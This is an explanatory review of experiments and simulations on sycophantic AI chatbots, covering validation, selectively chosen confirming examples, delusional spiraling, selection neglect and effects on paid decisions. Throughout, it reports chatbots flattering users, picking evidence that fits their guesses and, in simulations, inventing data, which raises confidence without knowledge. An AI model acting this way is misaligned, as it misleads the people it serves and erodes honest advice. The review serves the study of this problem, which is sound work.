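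This result arguably fits the word "overconfidence" in the paper's title better than the result on certainty does. Gun control has no agreed correct answer, so a participant who becomes 4 points more certain about it has not necessarily become too certain. The rule-discovery experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) is a stricter test because its task has a correct answer.

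### Which chatbot seems biased

Participants saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, although both were designed to take a side. The validating chatbot argued for gun control with supporters and against it with opponents, so both groups considered a chatbot unbiased because it agreed with them.

Cheng and colleagues found no such gap in their live chat, but they counted unprompted mentions of objectivity, which were rare. Rathje and colleagues had participants judge bias specifically, and political topics probably make people more alert to bias.

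Perceived bias can weaken a chatbot's influence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers gave some participants reason to see a chatbot as politically biased before it challenged a misconception they held. Those given the stronger version of this treatment were less likely to call the chatbot persuasive (*d* = −0.31) and less willing to have an AI challenge their opinions again (*d* = −0.20).

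In the study by Rathje and colleagues, disagreeing chatbots still moderated people's attitudes, even though people considered them biased. Getting people to use such chatbots may be the greater obstacle, because study participants have to finish the conversation, while ordinary users can switch to a chatbot that agrees with them.

### Four levels of sycophancy

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The objective version was instructed to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave a real reason to change it. The default version had no added instructions. The mildly sycophantic version led with agreement and raised concerns gently. The strongly sycophantic version had the instruction "Never say the user is wrong."

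Naveed and Fain first checked that the versions behaved differently. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the chatbot to accept a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the correct answer 82% of the time, the default version 60%, the mild version 45% and the strong version 9%. Without this pressure, all four scored between 53% and 54% on ordinary knowledge questions, so the instructions had changed how readily the chatbot gave in, not its general knowledge.

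In the opinion study, 200 people in the United States each talked with one version about three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics. The discussions averaged 3.4 exchanges. Participants rated their agreement and confidence on 5-point scales before and after each discussion.

| Version | Opinion changed | Opinion became stronger | Confidence fell |
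|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Default | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

The figures are percentages of discussions, and "stronger" means further from the neutral midpoint. People changed their rating about equally often with every version (*p* = 0.671). Their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points, with no significant difference between versions (*p* = 0.298). Every participant talked to an AI about the topic, so it is unclear whether the AI caused the rise. Thinking about a four-day workweek for several minutes might have had the same effect.

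The averages don't show that confidence fell more often with the objective version than with the default one. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of a fall were about five times as high (odds ratio 5.10, 95% confidence interval 1.92 to 13.56). The interval is wide because confidence fell in only about 20 of roughly 150 discussions with the objective version and about 5 of roughly 150 with the default. The test across all four versions narrowly missed significance after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes (*p* = 0.056).

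The falls in confidence do not follow the level of sycophancy, either. The strongly sycophantic version produced more falls than the default, though it should have produced the fewest if validation protected confidence. Some participants may have found its agreement too eager to be reassuring, but the numbers are so small that chance is a good explanation.

The objective version also moved people toward disagreeing with the proposals, by 0.36 points more than the default version did. Criticism may have moderated opinions here too. If most participants began by supporting the proposals, a chatbot that questioned their reasons would push the average toward disagreement. A smaller share of opinions became stronger with the objective version (19%) than with the other versions (26% to 28%), which fits this explanation. However, Naveed and Fain report those shares only descriptively, and caution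 that a move toward disagreement need not be a move away from a participant's original position.

### How users rated the four versions

People liked the objective version least. On 5-point scales, they rated it 0.78 points lower than the default for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Validating users more than the default did does not seem to have raised ratings further, since the default did not differ significantly from either sycophantic version on any of them. On a separate test of social sycophancy, the default validated users in 78% of replies, compared with 50% for the objective version and 94% for both sycophantic versions.

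Naveed and Fain call the mismatch between reliability and ratings an accuracy-approval gap. Their experiment does not show that people prefer wrong answers, because they measured accuracy on test questions and approval in conversations about policy. They also instructed the objective version of the chatbot to skip unnecessary praise and keep its replies short, and the sycophantic versions to be warm. People may therefore have disliked the objective version's bluntness rather than its independence. Testing a warm but objective version would have helped separate these explanations.

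In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbors. They revised each draft after at least two rounds of feedback from one of the four versions. People given the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic version. An AI grader's scores for the final emails did not differ significantly between versions (*p* = 0.959). The confidence intervals exclude differences from the default version larger than about 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Franker feedback therefore led to more rewriting without a noticeable gain in quality, at least on emails that many participants could probably write well already.

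### Why the two papers differ on confidence

The political experiments found that validation raised certainty, but Naveed and Fain found no difference in average confidence gains. Sample size is probably the main reason for the different results, since Naveed and Fain had about 50 people per version, while the first political experiment had about 270 per group.

The 95% interval for the 0.36-point shift in opinion runs from 0.164 to 0.560, which implies a standard error of 0.396 ÷ 3.92 ≈ 0.10 points. The certainty effect in the political experiment was 4.04% of the scale, which equals 0.16 points on a scale from 1 to 5. If the estimates for confidence are about as precise as the estimate for opinion, the study would detect an effect of that size only about 36% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with validation having no effect on confidence, but also with it having the same effect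 as in the political experiment.

The two studies also compared different kinds of chatbots. Rathje and colleagues compared the validating chatbot with a conversation about pets, and they told their disagreeing chatbot to challenge people. In Naveed and Fain's study, the objective version could agree with participants who gave sound reasons, as many must have on a question as open as the four-day workweek. The default version was already so agreeable that the sycophantic versions differed little from it. Both features would shrink the differences between groups.

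The effect of the topics is harder to predict. In the ranked-choice voting study, people who already knew about the system were less affected by both slanted information and sycophancy. If the same applies here, opinions on gun control should be harder to move than opinions on plastics, but explaining the discrepancy would require the opposite. Less familiar topics may, however, raise everyone's confidence, because almost any conversation supplies new arguments. The average gain of 0.38 points is nearly 10% of the scale, more than twice the certainty effect in the political experiment. A general rise of that size could easily hide a small additional effect of validation.

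The papers' findings are more consistent about criticism. Disagreeing chatbots made people less certain about politics, and people's confidence fell more often with the objective chatbot than with the default one. The evidence that a challenge can lower confidence is therefore somewhat broader than the evidence that validation raises it, which comes from the experiments by Rathje and colleagues.

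## Why might confidence rise without any gain in knowledge?

A chatbot can make someone more confident in a wrong idea by choosing true examples that fit it. Batista and Griffiths make this argument in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, released in February 2026. Even a person who reasons perfectly from the examples goes wrong if they mistake a selection for a fair sample, so the argument doesn't depend on vanity or carelessness. In a number puzzle, people who used an ordinary chatbot grew slightly more confident and rarely found the answer, while people who saw random examples found it five times as often. The argument applies less directly to advice about people's own lives.

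### How chosen examples raise confidence

The argument rests on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief after seeing evidence:

*P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) ÷ Σ [P(d | h′) × P(h′)]*

- *h* is a hypothesis, such as a possible rule, and *d* is the example the user sees.
- *P(h)* is how probable the user thinks *h* is before seeing the example.
- *P(d | h)* is how probable the example would be if *h* were true.
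- *Σ* adds up the product in brackets for every hypothesis *h′* under consideration, including *h*.
- *P(h | d)* is how probable the user should think *h* is afterward.

Suppose a hidden rule covers some of the numbers from 1 to 100. The narrow rule is "multiples of 10," which covers 10 numbers, and the broad rule is "any number from 1 to 100," which covers all 100. The user gives each a 50% chance and then sees the number 40. If the example is a random draw from the numbers that fit the true rule, 40 has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/100 under the broad one. The user's belief in the narrow rule becomes

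*(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 0.91.*

A second multiple of 10, such as 70, raises confidence in the narrow rule to 99%. This reasoning is sound for random draws, because if the broad rule were true, the first draw would rule out the narrow rule 90% of the time, and two multiples of 10 in a row would turn up only 1% of the time.

Now suppose the user has guessed "multiples of 10" and the AI picks examples to match. The user will see multiples of 10 whichever rule is true, so the example has a probability of 1/10 in both cases. A user who knew this would stay at 50%:

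*(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.5.*

A coincidence that should happen once in a hundred times now happens every time, but a user who did not know this would still become 91% and then 99% confident.

Batista and Griffiths call the user's current hypothesis *h\**. The user believes the examples come from the true process, but the AI draws them from *P(d | h\*)*. On average, each example then changes the logarithm of the odds of *h\** against a rival *h* by

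*Σ P(d | h\*) × log [P(d | h\*) ÷ P(d | h)],*

where the sum runs over all possible examples. This quantity is never negative, and it is zero only when the two hypotheses make every example equally likely. Nothing in it depends on which hypothesis is true, so confidence tends to rise by the same amount whether the user's guess is right or wrong.

### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the argument with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Wason told people that the sequence 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule and had them propose other sequences to test their guesses. According to *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), people favored overly specific rules such as "increasing even numbers" when the true rule was any increasing sequence.

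In the new version, an AI supplied the sequences, and the hidden rule was simply that the numbers were even. The 557 participants went through three rounds, beginning with 2-4-6. In each round they saw a sequence, stated their guess about the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Batista and Griffiths randomly assigned them to one of five conditions:

| Condition | How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
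|---|---|---|---|
| Random sequence | From a preset list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Rule disconfirming | To fit the hidden rule but not the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable | No instruction, but told to validate the user enthusiastically | 11.8% | not stated |
| Rule confirming | To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default GPT-5.1 | No instruction beyond running the task | 5.9% | +5.4 |

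Most of the preregistered predictions held:

- Discovery rates differed across the five conditions (*p* < .001).
- People found the rule less often with the default chatbot than with the disconfirming one (*p* = .043). This was a one-sided test, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference just includes zero.
- Confidence rose more with the confirming chatbot than with the disconfirming one (*d* = 1.04), including among people who never found the rule (*d* = 1.02).
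- Confidence also rose more with the default chatbot than with the disconfirming one (*d* = 0.87), and its own rise of 5.4 points was significant.
- The default and confirming chatbots did not differ significantly in discovery or confidence.

People found the rule less often with the confirming chatbot than with the disconfirming one, as predicted, but the difference was not significant (*p* = .143). The example given for the disconfirming chatbot suggests why it helped so little. The chatbot might show 2-8-14 to someone who had guessed "increases by 2." That rules out the guess, but the numbers still increase in equal steps, so the person could move to another rule that was too narrow.

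The analysis left out 53 people who gave no final guess and, for confidence, 45 who gave no final rating. Missing ratings were much more common in the random group (16.1%) than in the confirming group (1.8%). If people who were stuck gave up, this could make the random group's results look better than they were. But even if a further 16% of that group had failed to find the rule, its discovery rate would fall only to about 25%, still four times the default chatbot's.

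Batista and Griffiths also departed from their preregistered plan by recovering partial data from incomplete sessions instead of excluding them, changing the statistical test for discovery rates, and using a different language model to judge which guesses were correct. None of these changes seems likely to explain a fivefold difference.

In this task, fitting examples mostly preserved confidence that people already had. The default chatbot's users ended 62 points more confident than the random group, but only 5 of those points came from a rise in their own confidence. The other 57 came from a fall in the random group's confidence. To fall that far, the random group's average must have started at 57 or higher, so a single example had already made people fairly sure. Their later doubts were reasonable, since about 70% of them never found the rule.

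### Choosing evidence and flattering the user

The default chatbot had no instruction to agree with anyone, yet its users did about as badly as those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. Batista and Griffiths conclude that the two chatbots chose sequences in much the same way. The evidence for a close match is limited, because their exploratory test treated the two discovery rates as equivalent if they differed by less than 11.9 percentage points. The default rate was 5.9%, so a rate three times as high would have counted as equivalent.

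Users of the agreeable chatbot, which was told to make them feel intelligent and correct, discovered the hidden rule twice as often as users of the default chatbot. With about 100 people in each group, that gap could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that praise did more damage than the choice of examples. A user can also dismiss "great thinking!" as politeness, whereas a sequence that fits the rule looks like evidence, and would be good evidence if the chatbot had drawn it at random. This fits the political experiments, in which one-sided facts raised people's certainty more than validation did.

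Batista and Griffiths suggest several reasons why an ordinary chatbot would pick confirming examples. It may treat a stated guess as a request for supporting examples, or it may have learned in training that users reward agreement. It may also continue the conversation in the way most consistent with what the user has written.

Another possibility is that language models favor examples that fit a hypothesis even when there is no user to please. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) and *FALSIFYBENCH* had models solve puzzles like Wason's and measured how often they tested sequences that matched their own hypotheses. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, models that relied more on matching tests were much less likely to find the rule. Solving a puzzle differs from presenting one, so this evidence is only suggestive. But if models show the same tendency when choosing examples for users, training a chatbot to flatter less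 would not necessarily make its examples fairer.

### Can a chatbot mislead an ideal reasoner?

The number puzzle lasted three rounds. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a computer simulation, with no human participants, to model what could happen over a hundred rounds. They define "delusional spiraling" as a user becoming dangerously confident in an outlandish belief after long conversations with a chatbot.

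The simulated user wants to know whether something is true, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief. A user who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately collects some data points.
3. It reports one of them. With probability *π* it gives whichever report will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, and otherwise it reports a random data point truthfully.
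4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

According to the trade publication PPC Land, the user starts at 50% confidence, the chatbot collects two data points per round, and each point has a 3/5 chance of favoring the truth. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each value of *π*. They counted a conversation as catastrophic if the user ever became 99% confident of the false answer.

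With these settings, a report favoring the false answer multiplies its odds by 1.5, so reaching 99% confidence in it takes 12 more false-leaning reports than true-leaning ones. An impartial chatbot produces such an excess by chance less than 1% of the time. When the chatbot always validates and can invent data, half of the users end up convinced of the false answer and half of the true one, depending on which opinion they happened to voice first. Even at *π* = 0.1, catastrophic conversations were significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot.

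Restricting the chatbot to true data reduced the problem but did not remove it. In these settings, only 40% of data points favor the false answer, but the chance that at least one of two does is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. A chatbot that always validates can therefore support a mistaken user in 64% of rounds without inventing anything. The user's belief then affects what they say next, which affects what the chatbot selects.

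By the same calculation, when a user is already nearly convinced of the false answer, true but selected reports favor that answer more than half the time only if *π* is above about 0.42. Below that, the evidence moves the user back toward the truth on average, and a lasting false belief also requires bad luck. Chandra and colleagues take 50% to 70% as a rough sycophancy rate for leading models in 2025, but no one has measured how often chatbots select facts in the way the calculation assumes.

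This "ideal" user updates perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who knows how a validating chatbot chooses its reports and tries to work out how often it does so. Catastrophic conversations became far rarer. PPC Land notes that the chart for informed users has a scale that reaches only 1.5%, compared with 60% for users who assumed impartiality. The rate was still significantly above the impartial baseline for values of *π* from 0.1 to 0.5, then declined from 0.6 upward because constant validation is easy to detect. When the chatbot could report only true data, informed users found its selective reporting harder to spot and were misled more often than when it invented data.

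The numbers are small because, mathematically, someone who starts at 50% and correctly understands how the evidence arises can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood at most one time in 99, averaged over the values of *π* they consider possible. A much higher rate requires a mistaken assumption about the source. The paper's title is accurate, but the large effects in the simulation occur among users who don't know that the chatbot is selecting evidence.

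Chandra and colleagues argue that small risks matter when a billion people use chatbots. That is true in principle, but their simulation leaves out too much to show how large the real risk is. It has one yes-or-no question, treats all data points as equally informative, and makes the chatbot the user's only source, whereas a real person might ask a doctor or a friend. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) adds the user's liking for flattery and the genuineness of outside sources to a related model. That model has two stable states, one delusional and one not, and a user can switch between them.

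### Do people notice the selection?

In both models, the outcome depends on what the user assumes about the source. People can think about why someone chose the examples they see. Colantonio, Durkin and colleagues (2021), in *The Intentional Selection Assumption*, review studies in which learners generalized differently from the same examples depending on whether the person choosing them knew the concept. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* found that people drew narrower conclusions from similar examples when they had reason to think someone had picked them deliberately.

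People's ability to consider how examples were chosen could make them more overconfident when they use a chatbot. A student who trusts a teacher assumes that the teacher's examples are the most informative ones available, and so reaches a conclusion quickly. A user who sees the chatbot as a knowledgeable helper may do the same. The user would discount the examples only if they suspected that the chatbot had chosen them to agree with the user's view.

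Economists have tested how well people correct for sources that agree with them. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) paid participants to estimate the average of six random numbers between 50 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, and at least three numbers in total. Someone who guessed "above" might see 130, 110, 150 and 110, which average 125. The two hidden numbers must be below 100 and average 70, so the best estimate for all six is about 107.

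Participants had to pass a quiz on these rules before starting, yet many just averaged the visible numbers. Among those who followed a consistent method, 87% either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them completely. An on-screen reminder to consider the hidden numbers cut the error by about half, which suggests that many people had not thought of them.

López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, varied how much people knew. Participants estimated whether red balls made up 10%, 40% or 60% of an urn, with each equally likely. The computer drew five balls at a time and showed every red one, but only a tenth of the blue ones. There were 62 people in each group:

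| What participants knew | Guesses of 60% red |
|---|---|
| The exact selection rule | 31.3% |
| That some balls were hidden, but not which | 53.1% |
| Nothing about hidden balls | 56.6% |

An unbiased group would have guessed 60% about a third of the time. People who knew the exact rule guessed it about that often, probably because this task was simpler than Enke's. A vague warning barely helped, and all three groups were about equally confident. Confidence rose as the experiment went on, even though some people were seeing almost nothing but red balls from an urn they knew was at most 60% red.

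Chatbot users are most like the group with the vague warning. They may have heard that chatbots tend to agree, but they can't know what a particular reply left out. The warning-label experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues fits this pattern, since its banners lowered trust without making people feel less in the right. The researchers also cite similar results for overconfidence after political conversations. However, they suggest a different explanation, that validation may work by making people feel understood, which the banners did not change. If so, even an exact account of how the chatbot selects its points might not help, and the Bayesian argument would explain only part of the effect.

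Feedback can help people recognize a bad adviser. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants talked with an AI that had earlier been either helpful or unhelpful. When participants had received feedback on the results, the helpful AI persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference to how often it persuaded them. Someone who asks an AI whether they were right to leave a party early may never get such feedback.

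Some users notice validation on their own. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions about ChatGPT and found serious concern about sycophancy in about 9.5% of them, positive views of it in about 10%, and reports of lost trust in only 1.3%. Noticing that a chatbot is agreeable therefore doesn't always lead people to discount what it tells them.

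### From number rules to personal advice

Suppose a man believes his sister has stopped answering his messages because she is angry with him. She might instead be overwhelmed and answering nobody. If he asks a chatbot, it might point to the argument he and his sister had in March and her short answer at Easter. Both happened, but both fit either explanation. He would become more confident that she is angry without having learned anything that would help him decide between the two explanations.

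This resembles the number puzzle, except that the puzzle's AI could choose from many valid sequences, while this chatbot has only what the man has told it. He may have done much of the selecting himself, and an unbiased chatbot could not correct that by drawing at random from the truth. It could only ask about what he left out, such as whether she has been answering their mother.

The hidden rule was also broader than the guesses people tend to make from 2-4-6, and confirming examples are least useful in that situation. *Failing to Falsify* notes that when the true rule is narrower than the guess, testing an example that fits the guess can expose the mistake. Personal beliefs can be too broad as well as too narrow. For example, someone who believes "My sister never listens to me" might look for instances of it and find an evening when she did listen.

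Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that their task was abstract and the stakes were low. People have stronger opinions about their families than about number sequences, and stronger opinions should be harder to shift. But the researchers suggest that chatbots may be more reluctant to contradict users on sensitive subjects. The closest evidence so far is Ryu and colleagues' small study of moral dilemmas, in which confidence rose more after validating conversations than after neutral ones. Those dilemmas had no correct answer, so the study can't show whether the extra confidence was misplaced.

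The argument also assumes that every example comes from the user's own hypothesis, but real replies are often more mixed. According to an abstract reposted by Human Progress, AI advice in an experiment with paid choices favored users' initial leanings but moved their choices away from those leanings on average. The number game shows how this can happen, since a single 37 would rule out "multiples of 10" no matter how many multiples of 10 came before it.

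## Does validation distort choices that carry real payoffs?

In the broadest experiment on this question, talking with an ordinary chatbot moved people's choices away from the option they had first favored, even though most of the chatbot's arguments supported that option. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared choices with and without a chatbot in 30 tasks, most of them for real money. A more sycophantic chatbot left choices about where they would have been without AI, but made people more confident in their first leaning. Validation therefore influenced people, but useful information seems to have outweighed it. The result may not extend to personal conflicts, where the chatbot has only the user's account.

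### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 people in the United States in March 2026. The sample resembled US adults in gender and race but was somewhat younger and much better educated. The researchers preregistered the experiment and adapted their tasks from an earlier study of economic decisions, so they couldn't pick tasks likely to give a particular result.

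In 24 of the tasks, the decision could affect what participants or other people received. Some of these tasks had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on preferences, such as how to split an investment between savings and a stock fund, or how many tedious counting jobs to do at 25 cents each. The other six tasks were hypothetical:

- how much extra to pay each month to lease a hybrid car
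- how much the government should spend to cure a disease
- how strongly to support a bill that would raise both incomes and prices
- how much to pay for two bags of coffee
- what $100 in the stock market would be worth after three years
- what payment today would be worth as much as $100 in six months

Each participant completed ten randomly selected tasks. A computer then picked one of the ten and carried out the participant's decision, so someone who had agreed to do 12 counting jobs might have to do them. The stakes were still small, because most prizes were around $3 and each task had only a one-in-ten chance of counting.

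A computer also randomly assigned one of three conditions to each task:

- In the no-chat condition, participants decided on their own.
- The default-style chatbot had instructions to be friendly and brief. It was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models that the researchers tested.
- The more sycophantic chatbot had the same instructions plus a line telling it to "help them feel confident in the way they're leaning."

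Every participant experienced each condition at least three times, on different tasks. About half of the roughly 10,000 conversations used GPT-4o, and the rest used the newer GPT-5.2.

### One task from first leaning to final choice

The dictator game, a standard test of generosity, shows how a task worked:

1. The participant reads that they have $3 and can send any part of it to a randomly selected stranger. Whatever they send doubles, but there is a 10% chance that the doubled money disappears. They must answer two questions about these rules correctly before going on.
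2. They say whether they are leaning toward "Send little or nothing" or "Send a substantial amount."
3. In the no-chat condition, they go straight to the decision. In the other two, they start a conversation with a ready-made message that describes the game and states their leaning. They can edit this message before sending it. The conversation lasts between two and a half and four minutes.
4. They choose an amount from $0 to $3 on a slider.
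5. They rate how certain they are that the best amount for them is within 10 cents of their choice, and that it is on their side of $1.50. They also guess how many other participants sent more than $1.50, and a good guess can earn them 25 cents.

If the computer picks this task for payment, the money is actually transferred. Sending $1 costs the participant $1 and gives the stranger $1.80 on average (0.9 × $2). There is no correct amount to send, because the choice depends on how much the participant cares about the stranger's gain.

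### Measuring the gap between opposite leaners

Before the chat, participants said only whether they leaned toward sending a lot or a little, not how much they would send, so the researchers couldn't measure how far each person moved. Instead, they measured the gap between the average amounts the two groups sent. Suppose that without a chat, people who lean toward sending a lot send $2.00 on average, and people who lean toward sending little send $1.00. If the averages after a chat are $1.90 and $1.10, the gap has narrowed from $1.00 to $0.80, which is depolarization. If they are $2.10 and $0.90, the gap has widened to $1.20, which is polarization.

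To combine amounts of money, percentages and yes-or-no answers, Conlon and Schwardmann divided the choices in each task by the standard deviation of the no-chat choices. They then estimated

*Choice = α + β₀·LeanUp + β₁·T·LeanUp + β₂·T·LeanDown + ε*

- *LeanUp* is 1 for someone who leaned toward the higher option and 0 otherwise, and *LeanDown* is the reverse.
- *T* is 1 if the participant talked to the chatbot and 0 if not.
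- *α* is the average choice of people who leaned down and had no chat.
- *β₀* is the gap between opposite leaners without a chat.
- *β₁* is how far the chat moves people who leaned up, and *β₂* is how far it moves people who leaned down.
- *ε* covers everything else that affects a person's choice.

The change in the gap is *β₁ − β₂*, and a negative value means depolarization. If the standard deviation in the invented example were $1, *β₁* would be −0.10 and *β₂* +0.10, so the gap would change by −0.20 SD.

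### How one-sided the chatbots were

The researchers listed 201 arguments that might come up across the 30 tasks and noted which option each one favored. In the dictator game, for example, the doubling of the money favors sending more, and the risk of losing it favors sending less. A language model then read every conversation and marked which arguments the chatbot had raised. Four research assistants checked 160 conversations. They agreed with the model on 79% of the judgments and with one another on 73%.

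On average, 62% of the default-style chatbot's arguments favored the user's leaning, and the rest opposed it. For the more sycophantic chatbot, the share in favor was 77%.

The researchers compared how often each chatbot raised the same argument with people on opposite sides, because a share above half could also mean that people tend to lean toward the option with better arguments. Both chatbots adjusted their arguments to the user. The default-style chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument to someone whose side the argument supported than to someone on the other side, and the more sycophantic one was 59 points more likely.

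### What happened to choices, confidence and accuracy

The table compares each chatbot with the no-chat condition. All figures are in standard deviations, before adjustment for differences between participants and between tasks.

| Outcome | Default-style | More sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of people who leaned up | −0.113 | −0.012 (not significant) |
| Choices of people who leaned down | +0.103 | +0.021 (not significant) |
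| Gap in choices | −0.216 | −0.033 (not significant) |
| Gap in confidence that the higher option is better | −0.072 | +0.120 |
| Size of errors, tasks with a correct answer | −0.122 | −0.097 |
| Certainty, tasks with a correct answer | +0.155 | +0.170 |
| Certainty, other tasks | +0.127 | +0.196 |

Without a chat, people with opposite leanings were 1.03 SD apart. The default-style chatbot narrowed that gap by about a fifth, and both sides moved toward each other by similar amounts. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the gap is about −0.28 to −0.15.

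With the more sycophantic chatbot, the interval for the average effect runs from about −0.10 to 0.04, so a large average increase in polarization is unlikely. But this average combines two models that behaved differently (*p* = 0.001). The more sycophantic version of GPT-4o still narrowed the gap by 0.118 SD. With GPT-5.2, the gap was 0.054 SD wider than without a chat. That difference is not significant, but it is compatible with a widening of up to 0.14 SD. GPT-5.2 may have been better at following the instruction to build confidence.

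The more sycophantic chatbot also made people who leaned in opposite directions more confident in their own sides, although their choices did not move further apart. The rise in confidence fits the political experiments, in which validation made people more certain of their opinions. The result also suggests that increased confidence poorly predicts what people will do with their money, at least after one short conversation.

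The default-style chatbot helped people answer more accurately. One of the seven tasks with a correct answer involves two bags of marbles. The red bag holds 60% red marbles and the blue bag 40%, and the blue bag was twice as likely to be the one in use. Someone draws a red marble from the bag in use. The probability that it is the red bag is

*(1/3 × 0.6) ÷ (1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.4) ≈ 43%,*

and an answer within five percentage points can earn $3. A participant who leans toward the red bag has probably given too much weight to the marble and too little to the blue bag's head start. A chatbot that mentions the head start, even after praising the participant's reasoning, can save them from a costly mistake.

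The rise in certainty is weak evidence that people found the default-style chatbot informative, although Conlon and Schwardmann take it as further support for that conclusion. Some of the added certainty probably came from validation instead. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty at least as much, and significantly more in tasks without a correct answer, but it did not improve accuracy more. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, its effect on errors shrank to −0.043 SD and was no longer significant.

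The default chatbot did badly in the number puzzle, but there it supplied all the new evidence, and its users were compared with people who saw random examples. In the paid tasks, everyone had the full rules, and chatbot users were compared with people who had no help.

### How far the result depends on particular tasks

The size of the effect depends partly on three yes-or-no tasks: whether to cooperate with a partner, pay to vote, or reveal information to a customer. Someone who leans toward cooperating can only stay with that choice or switch, so any change of mind, even a random one, narrows the gap. When the researchers replaced these choices with people's certainty about which option was better, the adjusted effect across all tasks shrank from −0.207 to −0.134 SD. The smaller estimate is still clearly below zero and is probably safer to use.

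Conlon and Schwardmann don't report a separate average for the paid tasks, but the hypothetical tasks, which make up about a fifth of the data, can't plausibly explain the whole result. If the paid tasks had no effect, the hypothetical tasks would need an average effect of about −1.08 SD (−0.216 × 5), enough to erase the entire gap between people who leaned in opposite directions.

The estimate for the default-style chatbot was negative in 25 of the 30 tasks. At a lenient threshold of *p* < 0.10, the gap narrowed significantly in ten tasks and widened significantly in one, the hypothetical coffee purchase (*p* = 0.054). Thirty tests at that threshold should produce about three significant results by chance, split between the two directions, so there is little reason to think the coffee result is a real exception.

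The effect did not differ significantly between moral and other tasks, between tasks with and without a correct answer, or between simple and complex ones. This is limited evidence that the effect is similar across tasks, because the estimate for each group is less precise than the overall estimate. In the moral tasks, which include the dictator game, the gap changed by −0.070 SD, with an interval from about −0.21 to 0.07. Because that interval includes zero, the data do not show that the default-style chatbot narrows the gap in moral decisions.

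### What 249 experts expected

Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers from economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to find out whether anyone worries about validation in decisions about marbles and coffee. They described the 30 tasks to the researchers and asked what effect conversations with a ChatGPT-like chatbot would have.

Most experts (84.7%) correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic, and 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people who leaned opposite ways further apart. Only 10% predicted that the gap would narrow by at least 0.134 SD, the estimate that matches how the survey described the yes-or-no tasks. Economists and computer scientists gave similar answers, as did senior and junior researchers.

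Most of the experts were wrong about the direction, but they did not expect a large effect. The 110 who forecast individual tasks predicted an average widening of 0.08 SD. The survey may have led them to think more about validation than about information, because it defined sycophancy and asked them to assume it before they made their forecasts. Even so, their answers are a good response to the skeptic, since most experts did expect distortion in these tasks.

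### Why a validating chatbot could bring choices closer

Conlon and Schwardmann propose that the default-style chatbot gave people useful information, and that this outweighed the pull of validation. They suggest three reasons why a minority of opposing arguments could matter so much:

- People have usually thought of the arguments for their own leaning already, so an opposing one is more likely to be new to them.
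- A little flattery may make people more willing to listen to a different view.
- People may know that chatbots tend to agree and discount the agreement.

Two of the published conversations come from a task in which three people each decide how much of $3 to put into a shared fund, which grows by 20% before they split it equally. Both participants leaned toward contributing little. The default-style chatbot told one that holding back was tempting but that everyone would end up with less if all three did. That participant contributed $1.61. The more sycophantic chatbot told the other to trust their instincts, and that participant contributed nothing.

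The example also shows why a narrower gap isn't necessarily an improvement. Each dollar in the fund returns only 40 cents to the person who contributes it, so the first participant gave up about 97 cents to benefit the group. Whether that was a better decision depends on their values.

The best evidence that one-sided arguments matter is the difference between the two randomly assigned chatbots. Across tasks, each additional percentage point of supporting arguments was also associated with a shift of about 0.011 SD toward polarization. At that rate, the 15-point difference between the chatbots should produce a shift of about 0.17 SD, close to the 0.18 SD the researchers found. If the same trend continued, choices would begin to polarize once supporting arguments made up about 80% of the total. This threshold is only a rough guess because neither chatbot averaged that much, but it would help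 explain why chatbots that offered one-sided facts made political attitudes more extreme.

Within the conversations, the share of supporting arguments predicted choices better than agreement did, and flattery predicted them least well. This evidence is indirect because the researchers did not randomly vary the three separately. A participant who argues hard for a position may draw out more supporting arguments and also be less likely to change their mind. The instruction to build confidence does not separate the effects of tone and content either, because it changed both.

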